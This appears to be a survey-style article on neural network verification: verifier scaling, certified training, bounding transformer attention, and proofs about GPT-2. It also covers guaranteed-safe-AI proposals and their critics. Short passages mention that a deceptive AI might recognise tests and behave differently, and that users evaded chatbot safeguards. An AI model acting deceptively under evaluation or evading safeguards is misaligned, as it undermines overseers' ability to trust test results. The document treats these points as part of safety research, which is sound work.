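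Once branching starts, the verifier reuses most of the old limits, so each case needs less memory than the table suggests. But memory still determines how many cases fit on the GPU at once. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on verifying controllers, mentions batches of tens of thousands of cases, but image classifiers allow far fewer. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report that the largest batches that fitted on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, were 1,024 cases for CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, 512 for the wide version, and 16 for the TinyImageNet networks. TinyImageNet has 20 times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and its images have four times as many pixels, which probably accounts for most of the drop.

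### Certified training and its price

Instead of improving the verifier, one can train a network that is easier to verify. The loss in certified training includes a term for the worst output that the bounds allow within the radius. MTL-IBP, the method behind the networks in the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, minimises

w · (loss from guaranteed bounds) + (1 − w) · (loss on an attacked image),

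where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The bounds come from simple intervals. Training thus favours weights that keep the intervals narrow, and a narrow interval is less likely to include both negative and positive values. The radius starts at zero and grows during training, since the bounds would otherwise be uselessly wide at the beginning. Oddly, intervals currently give better results in training than tighter relaxations do.

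An older form of certified training, based on LP relaxations, shows how much this can help. Salman and colleagues applied it to the digit classifier with two hidden layers and compared the result with adversarial training at radius 0.1:

| Training | Error on unaltered images | Robust error, lower limit | Upper limit, exact solver | Upper limit, LP-ALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 3.3% | 16.3% | 34.4% | 61.6% |
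| Certified | 4.1% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 17.2% |

With certified training, the exact solver settled every image within the hour, and LP-ALL came within three percentage points of the true value. The training raised the error rate on unaltered digits by less than one percentage point. The increase was much greater at larger radii, and a network trained for a radius of 0.3 misclassified 39% of the unaltered digits.

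On colour photographs, accuracy suffers even at small radii. Ladner and colleagues list the six networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained for the 2026 benchmark. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which alpha-beta-CROWN proved robustness within 1,000 seconds:

| Dataset and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified plus timeouts |
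|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

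An ordinary residual network trained only on CIFAR-10 classifies about 95% of the test images correctly, and since 2020 large networks pre-trained on other images have exceeded 99%. At radius 8/255, certified training therefore loses nearly 40 percentage points of accuracy and still provides a guarantee for only about one image in three. Part of the difference comes from the architecture, because CNN-7 is small and old-fashioned.

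At this radius, the certified accuracy of published CIFAR-10 networks barely rose between 2021 and 2024, from 35.0% to 35.4%. Kaulen and colleagues then searched automatically over training settings, with 300 training runs for each method, and again reached only 35.4%. Certified accuracy has improved more at smaller radii. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, it rose from about 18% in 2021 to 31% in their search. All these figures are somewhat inflated, because researchers in this area commonly tune their settings on the test images. When the team tuned on separate images instead, the results were worse.

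### Why the wider network did worse

Nearly half (1,433) of alpha-beta-CROWN's 2,994 timeouts on these six networks came from the wide CIFAR-10 network for radius 2/255. Widening this network raised its ordinary accuracy by two percentage points but lowered its certified accuracy by almost six.

The wide network is not necessarily less robust, because a timeout lowers certified accuracy just as a counterexample does, and timeouts rose by nearly eight percentage points. The last column of the table shows what certified accuracy would be if every image that timed out were robust, and the wide network is ahead there. It would be the more robust network if at least three quarters of the timeouts on both networks were robust images.

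The extra width makes the network harder to verify. CNN-7 has about 230,000 ReLUs and the wide version about 459,000, so more neurons can be unstable. If Kaulen used the same batch sizes as in the training study, the GPU also held half as many cases at a time for the wide network. Training may also have contributed. The wide network's higher ordinary accuracy could mean that its training settings put less weight on the guaranteed bounds, which would make them looser.

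Widening made no difference to the timeouts at radius 8/255, probably because training for such a large radius leaves little work for branching. For one published pair of MTL-IBP settings, CROWN alone certified 50% of the images at 2/255, while a complete verifier reached 63% and attacks put the ceiling at 69%. At 8/255 the three figures were 32%, 35% and 38%. (They come from separately trained copies of the networks, so they are only roughly comparable.)

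### Would more hardware help?

For the networks trained at 8/255, unlimited computing power could raise certified accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, because alpha-beta-CROWN timed out on only 1.3% of the images and settled the rest. The low accuracy comes from how the networks were trained.

More computing power could matter for the wide network at 2/255, where 14% of the images timed out, but extra time brings little improvement. The training study used alpha-beta-CROWN to verify ten MTL-IBP networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images each, which took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds would have reduced this to 208 hours, so the last 900 seconds allowed per image took up 84% of the time. The study describes this saving as more than tenfold, but its figures give a factor of about six. The extra time raised certified accuracy somewhat but hardly changed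 which networks offered the best compromise between ordinary and certified accuracy. The study concludes that researchers should train networks that are quick to verify rather than rely on ever longer time limits.

The poor returns are to be expected, because each unstable neuron (one that could be either active or inactive) can double the number of cases. At the 1,800 cases a second that Beta-CROWN reached on a small image classifier, a verifier gets through 1.8 million in 1,000 seconds. That is slightly less than 2²¹, so the verifier could handle about 20 unstable neurons if it had to bound every combination. The cases are independent, so 1,000 GPUs could at best process 1,000 times as many, which is about 2¹⁰ and would add only ten neurons. Running all 1,000 GPUs for a year instead of 1,000 seconds would add another 15, for a total of about 45. The network with three hidden layers in the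 Clip-and-Verify experiments had 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons.

Verifiers succeed on such networks only because they can discard most combinations after a few splits. Extra hardware helps with properties already close to the limit but does little for those that need 50 more splits on every branch. More GPU memory has a similarly modest effect on the layer width a verifier can handle. Going from 24 GB to the 80 GB of an H100 makes room for the full coefficient matrix of a layer only 1.8 times as wide.

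Better algorithms can help more than extra hardware because they reduce the number of cases. With its cutting planes, GCP-CROWN needed about an eightieth as many cases as Beta-CROWN on the small image classifier, a gain equivalent to 80 times the hardware. Algorithms are still improving. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) adds a step to alpha-beta-CROWN that tries splits in advance, with one pass of alpha-CROWN each, and records what they imply for other neurons. On four sets of CIFAR and TinyImageNet problems, with a single GPU, the modified verifier proved more properties and took less time on average. The extra step took 0.2% to 6% of the running time.

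## How far are verified networks from frontier models?

VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition, has 138 million parameters. Kimi K2, a language model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, has about one trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many. The larger of the two networks in the ViT benchmark has about 76,000 parameters, so Kimi K2 is about 13 million times its size. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not disclose the sizes of their leading models.

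For verification, the ViT network is a fairer comparison than VGGNet16 because language models are also transformers. The central operation in transformers, attention, is much harder to bound than VGGNet16's convolutions and ReLUs. Some cGAN networks contain transformers and are larger, but they have only five inputs. The ViT networks also differ from language models in ways that the parameter count does not reflect. The table includes the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, because researchers often use it to test verification methods for language models.

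| | ViT benchmark | GPT-2 (smallest) | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 68,000–76,000 | 124 million | about 1 trillion |
| Layers | 2 or 3 | 12 | 61 |
| Attention heads per layer | 3 | 12 | 64 |
| Longest input | 4 or 16 image patches | 1,024 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| Possible outputs | 10 classes | 50,257 tokens | about 160,000 tokens |

The vision transformer (ViT) networks classify only 60% and 62% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, according to Ladner and colleagues.

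Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for each token. Most of its layers contain 384 subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. This saves computation when the model runs, but a verifier could not ignore the other experts, because the router's choice may change from one allowed input to another. The verifier would have to bound every expert that the router might pick, as well as the jump in the output when one expert replaces another.

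### Why attention is hard to bound

An attention head computes three lists of numbers for each token i: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then compares every query with every key and uses the results to average the values:

score aᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

weight sᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ) / (exp(aᵢ₁) + exp(aᵢ₂) + …)

output oᵢ = sᵢ₁v₁ + sᵢ₂v₂ + …

Here d is the length of a query, and the formula for the weights is called softmax. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first algorithm for verifying the robustness of such networks. It identified two difficulties that earlier work had not discussed: attention combines several varying quantities in one nonlinear step, and the result for each token depends on all the other tokens.

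The score multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose that q and k both equal x, which lies between −1 and 1. Their product is x², which is never negative. A verifier that treats q and k as independent has to allow anything from −1 to 1. Straight lines do not solve this. The best lower ones are

qk ≥ q + k − 1 and qk ≥ −q − k − 1,

and both still allow −1 at q = k = 0, where the true product is 0. In GPT-2, each score adds up 64 such products and divides the sum by 8, so with ranges this wide the score could be off by as much as 8. Softmax then applies the exponential function, which turns an error of 8 into a factor of almost 3,000.

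A more flexible kind of set can avoid this loss. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses constrained polynomial zonotopes. (The first author is Zhen Zhang of the Technical University of Munich, not Huan Zhang of the alpha-beta-CROWN team.) An ordinary zonotope multiplies each direction by one number e from −1 to 1, and the polynomial version also allows products of these numbers. It can store the score above as e² and use the fact that e² lies between 0 and 1. On a small test transformer, the method was used to certify which token gets the most attention. Its success rate was 7.5 to more than 40 percentage points higher than CROWN's, depending on the radius.

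Softmax causes a different loss of precision. Its weights always add up to 1, but a verifier that bounds each weight separately ignores this. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which token A's weight lies between 0.5 and 0.7, B's between 0.3 and 0.5, and C's between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow A and B to both have a weight of 0.5. But the three lower limits already add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and A always gets the most attention.

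*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) computes exact bounds on a softmax-weighted average when each token's score has a known range. Raising one token's score moves the average towards that token's value, so the lowest and highest averages occur when every score is at one end of its range. The bounds are exact only for this step, because giving each score a separate range discards the relations between scores.

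Layer normalisation is a third source of error. For each token, it subtracts the mean of the token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so the divisor depends on the input. With only two numbers, (0.1, 0) becomes about (1, −1), and (−0.1, 0) becomes about (−1, 1), so a small change in one input flips the sign of both outputs. The ViT proposers instead used batch normalisation, whose mean and standard deviation are fixed during training. In a finished network it is therefore a linear step and adds no error to the bounds.

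Layer normalisation does have one helpful property. If a token has d numbers, the normalised ones add up to 0 and their squares add up to d. Let one of them be t. The others then add up to −t, so their squares add up to at least t²/(d − 1). This gives

t² + t²/(d − 1) ≤ d, and therefore |t| ≤ √(d − 1).

GPT-2 has d = 768, so no normalised number can exceed about 28. This limit holds at any depth and for any radius, and Zhang and colleagues use it to keep the bounds from growing out of control. The limit is loose, however, since a typical normalised number is around 1.

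Long inputs multiply all these errors. With 16 image patches, a head computes 16² = 256 scores. With 128,000 tokens, it computes about 8 billion, even if each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. But methods for bounding transformers are improving. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei et al., 2026) reports tighter intervals than earlier methods, with an advantage that grows with depth.

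### What researchers have proved about language models

Much of the research on verifying transformers outside the competition concerns encoders that classify text, rather than models that write it. Shi and colleagues certified classifiers that judge whether a text is positive or negative. They bounded how far the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, can move without changing the label. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) also covers only encoders and looks for the largest such distance.

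Complete verification is possible for attention that uses sparsemax instead of softmax. Sparsemax is piecewise linear and gives many tokens a weight of exactly zero. In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) used this to calculate the exact largest radius with a mixed-integer solver that also accepts products of variables. They tested the method on lane-departure warning for cars and found that transformers are not necessarily more robust than simpler networks on this task. The method does not apply to ordinary language models, which use softmax.

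The most detailed results for a model that writes text come from Zhang and colleagues. They let every number in every token's embedding vary by up to ε and checked whether the model's output, or the token that receives the most attention in a given layer, stayed the same. The table compares the share of cases their method proved with the share in which sampling and attacks found no change, which is an upper limit on what any method could prove. BERT-tiny is a sentiment classifier with about 4.4 million parameters.

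| Model | What stays the same | ε | Certified | Upper limit | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | sentiment label | 0.002 | 95% | 98% | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | next token, among the 20 likeliest | 0.002 | 90% | 90% | 18 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | main target of attention, second layer | 0.001 | 48% | 78% | 22 |
| GPT-2 medium, 355 million | main target of attention, second layer | 0.0005 | 41% | 91% | 2,700 |

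The 90% for GPT-2 is 45 of 50 prompts and excludes more than 50,000 less likely tokens. Including those tokens, with a cruder bound, lowers the result to 20 of 50, or 40%. In the last two rows, GPT-2 medium has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2, but each input took about 120 times as long, even with a radius half as large. Plain CROWN certified only 0.2% of the attention targets in the second layer of GPT-2 and 0.8% in GPT-2 medium.

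These experiments used short inputs. The second-layer tests on GPT-2 varied 6,144 numbers, or eight tokens of 768 numbers each. The method is also incomplete.

The results for whole models are not quite proofs either. Passing sets through GPT-2 layer by layer made them too large to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues approximate all the layers at once with a linear function around the original prompt. The method keeps the 128 input directions that matter most and puts everything else, including the approximation error, into a remainder for each token. A proof needs a remainder at least as large as the true error. A formula gives a value guaranteed to be large enough, but it is very large, so they estimate the remainder from samples and double it (for BERT-tiny, they multiply it by 1.5). On a four-layer test network, the guaranteed value was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate.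 They call all their results sound and found no counterexample in 450 tests, but sampling cannot rule out a larger error between the sampled points.

Larger language models have appeared only in narrower tests. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the verifier CORA on models from GPT-2 up to R1-Distill-Qwen, which has 1.8 billion parameters. Interpretability researchers often replace part of a model with a simpler, understandable component, and this work bounds how faithfully the replacement imitates the original. CORA's method is sound but incomplete, and it analyzes the model one block at a time. This keeps errors from building up over many layers, but the results concern the replacements and not the model's final answer.

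The NeuralSAT developers Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen are also working on GPT models, with Thanh Le. Ladner and colleagues cite their September 2026 paper, *ZonoGPT: Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models*. An abstract domain is a family of shapes, such as boxes or zonotopes, that a verifier uses to enclose a network's values. Set-based methods can also express properties other than robustness. For example, *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses zonotopes to certify fairness.

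### How much text a proof covers

The radii in the GPT-2 experiments are so small that the certified regions contain no other text. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. For a user who can only type, the certificate covers a single prompt, and running the model once on that prompt would give the same information. The larger radius would have to grow about 14-fold to reach one other token, and a verifier's approximation errors usually grow faster than the radius.

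Such certificates can still reveal something about a model's internals. Earlier interpretability research identified two attention heads in GPT-2's first layer that detect repeated words. At ε = 0.0005, one head provably kept its main target on all 60 test prompts, while the other provably did so on only one. The unaltered prompts alone would not have revealed this difference.

A verifier can also use regions built from real sentences. For BERT-tiny, Zhang and colleagues took five paraphrases of equal length and enclosed their embeddings, and all mixtures of them, in one region. This region was up to 3,500 times as wide as the usual one. One attention head in the first layer provably kept its main target in 43 to 57% of cases and another in 0 to 57%, depending on the set of paraphrases. These results concern attention in one layer, not the classifier's answer. Inserting or deleting a word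 is harder to represent because it shifts every later token to a new position.

There are too many possible prompts to check one by one. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which gives about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model would, in the worst case, have to try every sequence. The paper concludes that proofs about many texts require a set of inputs with a compact description, such as all texts that match a pattern, and a method that can use that description directly.

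An alternative is to build a model whose output can change by at most K times as much as its input. This limit, called a Lipschitz bound, holds for all inputs, not just those near one prompt. But the limits multiply from layer to layer. If each of 61 layers could double a change, the guaranteed limit for the whole model would be 2⁶¹, or about 2 × 10¹⁸. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* also objects that strict limits would prevent attention from focusing sharply on one token, which many tasks require.

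For the largest language models, researchers have mostly turned to other kinds of guarantee. *Vertex-Softmax* lists several, none of which covers the network's own worst-case behaviour. Erase-and-Check, for example, protects a safety filter against attackers who add a limited number of tokens to a harmful prompt. It deletes tokens and runs the filter on each shortened version. One of these versions is the original harmful prompt, so the attack fails as long as the filter recognises that prompt. This guarantee works for a model of any size because it doesn't depend on the model's internals. Other methods give statistical guarantees for typical prompts, or check an agent's actions while it runs.

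*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) comes closer to analysing the model itself. It tests a specialised GPT-2 transformer that turns a description of a mechanical part into a sequence of manufacturing operations. The method calculates a certified range for the probability that the output breaks a given rule, and finds the most likely sequence that breaks it. The result can be a range because the checker may not have explored every sequence. If the violations found so far have a total probability of 2% and the unexplored sequences account for another 5%, the true probability is between 2% and 7%. This kind of analysis suits a model with a small vocabulary and short outputs much better than a general chatbot.

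### Two benchmarks that only look like language models

SafeNLP has two networks, one to recognise questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and one to recognise medical queries. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, which the verifiers do not check, turns each sentence into an embedding, and safeNLP uses embeddings of 30 numbers. Each verified network passes an embedding through 128 ReLUs and outputs two scores, so it has 30 × 128 + 128 + 128 × 2 + 2 = 4,226 parameters.

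To define a property, the proposers take a sentence and create variants of it by changing characters, replacing words or having a language model rephrase it. They find the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the variants. The property holds if the network assigns every point in the box to the right class.

A proof covers a new paraphrase only if Sentence-BERT places it inside the box, and nobody has verified that it does. Alpha-beta-CROWN refuted 662 of the 1,080 properties in 2026, but its counterexamples are hard to interpret because the points it found may not be embeddings of actual sentences.

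The shape of the region also affects how much a verifier can prove. *NLP Verification* (2024), the paper behind the benchmark, reports that alpha-beta-CROWN proved 88% of one medical classifier's properties with rotated boxes, while CORA proved 56% with zonotopes. The difference probably comes from the verifiers, because zonotopes can fit the data more closely than boxes. But both the verifier and the shape differ in this comparison, so it cannot separate their effects.

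The smart-turn-multimodal benchmark, new in the 2026 extended track, has one network and 50 instances. The network is probably *Smart Turn Multimodal*, an open model that predicts whether a person has finished speaking, so that a voice assistant can reply at the right time. The model writes no text. It has about 20 million parameters and combines two networks. One processes eight seconds of sound with the encoder of Whisper Tiny, a small speech recogniser, and the other processes about one second of video. The model is based on Pipecat's *Smart Turn v3.x*, an audio-only version that has 8 million parameters and works on the sound wave rather than a transcript.

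Competitors found counterexamples to all 50 properties. Since none of the properties was true, the benchmark provides no evidence on whether current methods could bound a network of this type.

### Why the trends are hard to extrapolate

The competition's largest network has stayed the same since 2022, but this depends on what people propose and what the other teams vote for, so it does not mark a technical limit. A larger network would not necessarily be a sign of progress either, because someone could set a size record simply by choosing properties with a tiny radius.

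GPU memory limits the size of the networks that a machine can verify. A GPU with 24 GB can hold at most six billion 32-bit weights, even before the verifier stores any bounds. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) spreads the weights and the matrices used for bounding over several GPUs, as developers do when they train large language models. This could raise the size limit considerably, but it does not tighten the bounds.

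The trend for language models depends on what one measures. Kimi K2 has almost six times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion in 2020. But GPT-3 used all its parameters for every token, and Kimi K2 uses less than a fifth as many per token. The longest input grew from 2,048 tokens to 128,000, which multiplies the number of attention scores per head by about 3,900. A forecast based on total parameters would not account for the drop in parameters used per token or the growth in input length.

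The gap is also hard to measure in years. Zhang and colleagues published their results on GPT-2 in 2026, seven years after the model came out. But they certified tiny regions with an estimated remainder, and nothing indicates that the same method would reach today's models in another seven years, by 2033. Progress could be faster, too, since it often comes from a change of method rather than steady growth. In the second layer of GPT-2, for example, passing sets through the network layer by layer certified none of the attention targets, while approximating the layers all at once certified 48%.

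## What would verification have to prove about a frontier model to be useful?

Even if a verifier could handle a model as large as Kimi K2, over input regions wide enough to contain real text, someone would still have to write down the property to prove. The allowed inputs are easy to specify, since "every sequence of up to 128,000 tokens" is precise, though hopeless to check. But nobody knows how to write an output condition that rules out deception or dangerous help.

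### What a robustness proof would leave out

Local robustness avoids this problem because it only requires an answer to stay the same. Take a chatbot that answers the question "How do I make a nerve agent?" with "I can't help with that." Let x be the embeddings of the question and N(x)ₜ the score of token t as the first token of the reply. The reply's first token is robust with radius ε if

N(x′)_I > N(x′)ₜ for every other token t and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

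A proof would guarantee that the reply still starts with "I" when an attacker slightly changes the embeddings. It would not guarantee a refusal, because "I would start with" begins the same way. The verifier could repeat the proof for each later token until the refusal is complete. But the regions certified so far contain no text except the original prompt. Even a radius large enough to include misspellings would probably leave out translations, role-play, and a series of innocent-looking questions that together make the same request.

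The formula also contains nothing about harm. A person judged the original reply acceptable, and the proof only shows that nearby inputs get the same reply. If the chatbot had replied with harmful instructions, the same kind of proof would show that nearby inputs also get those instructions.

### Why deception and harm have no formula over tokens

The sentence "The bridge is open" is honest if the speaker believes it and deceptive if the speaker knows the bridge is closed. The tokens are identical in both cases, so no list of forbidden outputs can define deception.

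*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar problem with harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on facts about the world, so a formula for harmful advice would need a detailed model of the world. One could instead require that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but the verifier would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

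A learned classifier h that scores how harmful a text is could stand in for the missing formula. A verifier can then treat the model and h as one network and try to prove that the score stays below a threshold. The cGAN benchmark already joins two networks in this way. A proof would show that the model never writes anything that h flags, but harmful text that h misses would still get through. Training the model to pass the check could make such text more common. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of this effect, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure that tracks harm well in normal situations can stop doing so once a system optimises for it.

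### Proofs about actions instead of networks

Dalrymple and 16 coauthors, including Reluplex co-developer Clark Barrett, propose verifying the effects that an AI system's outputs would have on the world. Their approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model predicts the effects of an action, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the predicted effects meet the specification or puts an upper bound on the probability that they don't.

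In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose requiring an AI system to supply a safety proof with every action it recommends. A small, simple program can check the proof, and the AI system cannot prove a false theorem, however intelligent it is. The verifier can check the proposed action without examining the system that proposed it, so that system can be a black box of any size. Drones, DNA synthesisers and GPUs would contain secure hardware that blocks any action without a valid proof.

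Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most powerful verified systems will not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover algorithms and write them as ordinary code with proofs attached. If this worked, nobody would have to bound the outputs of a network with a trillion parameters.

The main argument for verification is that testing cannot provide enough confidence. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also predict behaviour in real use only if that use resembles the test, and a deceptive system might recognise the test and behave differently.

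### A complete proof for a simple car

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with all three components. A neural controller steers a simulated car along a road 6 metres wide, in a changing crosswind and with an inaccurate position sensor. The specification requires the car to stay within 3 metres of the centre of the road. The world model assumes that the wind shifts by at most 1 per step and that the sensor is off by at most 0.25.

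The controller takes the current sensor reading x and the previous one y, and outputs a change in velocity c(x, y). The verifier has to prove one property of this network:

|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25.

A short calculation shows why this is enough. In each step, the car's position changes by its velocity plus the wind. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be three consecutive positions, e₀ and e₁ the sensor errors at the first two, and d the last shift in the wind. Then y = p₀ + e₀ and x = p₁ + e₁, and the equations of motion give

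p₂ = (c(x, y) + 2x − y) − 2e₁ + e₀ + d.

The part in brackets has an absolute value below 1.25, and the other terms add at most 0.5, 0.25 and 1, so the total is below 3. If the car is on the road at two consecutive steps, it stays on the road at every later step.

The verifier Marabou checks the property of the network, and Agda, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, checks the argument about the car. The two need different descriptions of the same property because the network's inputs are scaled to run from 0 to 1, so 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. A mistake in this translation would invalidate the combined proof. Daggitt and colleagues call the difficulty of linking the two proofs the "embedding gap", and their tool, Vehicle, generates both descriptions from one specification.

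The guarantee has no time limit, whereas most automated tools for such systems, including CORA and NNV, calculate forward step by step and so cover only a fixed number of steps (Daggitt 2026, *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*). But the guarantee depends on the assumptions about the wind and the sensor. If the wind could shift by 1.5, the sum would be 3.5 and the proof would fail. The method also requires translating the goal into a formula about the network. This took a few lines of algebra for "stay on the road", but nobody knows how to do it for "do no harm".

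### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to rule out bugs in its landing software, but their proof did not cover the physical landing or a defective transistor. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

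Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dalrymple and colleagues give, as one example, a system that verifies, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Dickson argues that this would require simulating a virus in a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of the life of a very simple cell of two billion atoms, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared such demands to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

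A reader commenting on Dickson's essay objects that the 2024 paper also proposes a narrower check, proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. This is much more realistic because it does not require a model of the human body, but it would not protect against unlisted pathogens.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the general objection. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that it shows to be safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

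(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.1%, this is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000, so long plans require an extremely accurate model or repeated checks along the way.

They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not show that the resulting guarantee would be strong.

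People may be the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable. They suggest describing a person by a set of possible behaviours and proving the plan safe for all of them, as the car proof covers every allowed shift in the wind. As in bound propagation, the guarantee is false if the set leaves out something people really do, and the proof fails if the set is too wide.

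Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, answered Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One commenter there asked how anyone would construct such a set for human psychology. For a persuasive chatbot, a set wide enough to contain every listener's reaction would probably include harmful reactions to almost any conversation, so the verifier would approve very little. Another objection in the comments, that planning for monitoring is pointless if one already has a guarantee, is weaker because the guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate. In the car example, a monitor could detect a stronger gust than the model allows and hand control to a backup system.

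Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a proof describes the model they are using. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot tell which model is answering. Methods for proving properties of secret networks, such as the one in *Certified but Private*, may solve part of this problem, but the user would still need evidence that the network described in the proof is the one that produced the answer.

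### Narrower aims since 2025

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI have since focused more on limited applications. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes the approach in its research agenda but notes that the guarantees may apply to only some modules of a system.

The British research agency ARIA has funded work on the approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems and extend its tools for modelling and proof.

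Ammann, now the director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to the tools, and its first area of application is cybersecurity. Software suits formal proof because a programming language has exact rules, which largely take the place of a world model.

The two sides are close on this point. Dickson expects formal verification to remain useful for finding flaws in code, and Hatfield-Dodds also favours verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. The two sides still disagree about whether guarantees can ever extend to biology and human behaviour. AI that writes proofs quickly reduces the work of verification, but Dickson's main objections concern the world model and the specification, and a better prover does not provide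 these.

Other researchers want AI systems to learn the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that a verifier can analyse and whose errors can be measured. But a model that predicts well may still be unsafe to rely on. Yu's survey, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), warns that errors can also enter through sensors, memory, planning and later updates.

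### Weaker and narrower guarantees

Several methods give up part of what a full proof offers in exchange for scale or a clearer property:

| Method | What it guarantees | Scale so far |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | The answer stays the same near one input, with a small chance of error | Large image classifiers |
| Conformal methods | A randomly drawn input rarely breaks the property | Any network that one can run many times |
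| Compact proofs | A minimum average accuracy over all inputs | Transformers with one layer |
| Component proofs | One part of a system meets its own property | 275 to 262,000 parameters in the examples below |

Randomised smoothing changes how one uses the network. Instead of classifying an input once, the user adds random noise to it many times and takes the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability of the most common answer, with p above one half. The answer then cannot change for any perturbation whose Euclidean length is less than

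σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.99 this number is 2.33, so noise of 0.5 gives a radius of about 1.16. The user has to estimate p from samples, which is where the small chance of error comes from.

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test images within a Euclidean radius of 0.5, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. The radius limits the combined change to all 150,528 values, so if every value changes equally, each can change by only a third of a brightness step. The method works for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs, but it needs thousands of runs on noisy copies of each input. The guarantee applies only to the majority vote over such copies, not to the original network. For a chatbot,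 it would not rule out answers that are stable but harmful, and neither would any other robustness proof.

The verifiers NNV and n2v use conformal methods for some networks. In the simplest version, one draws 999 random inputs from the allowed set and records how close each comes to violating the property. If a new input comes from the same distribution, each of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance that the new one is worse than all the others is at most 1 in 1,000.

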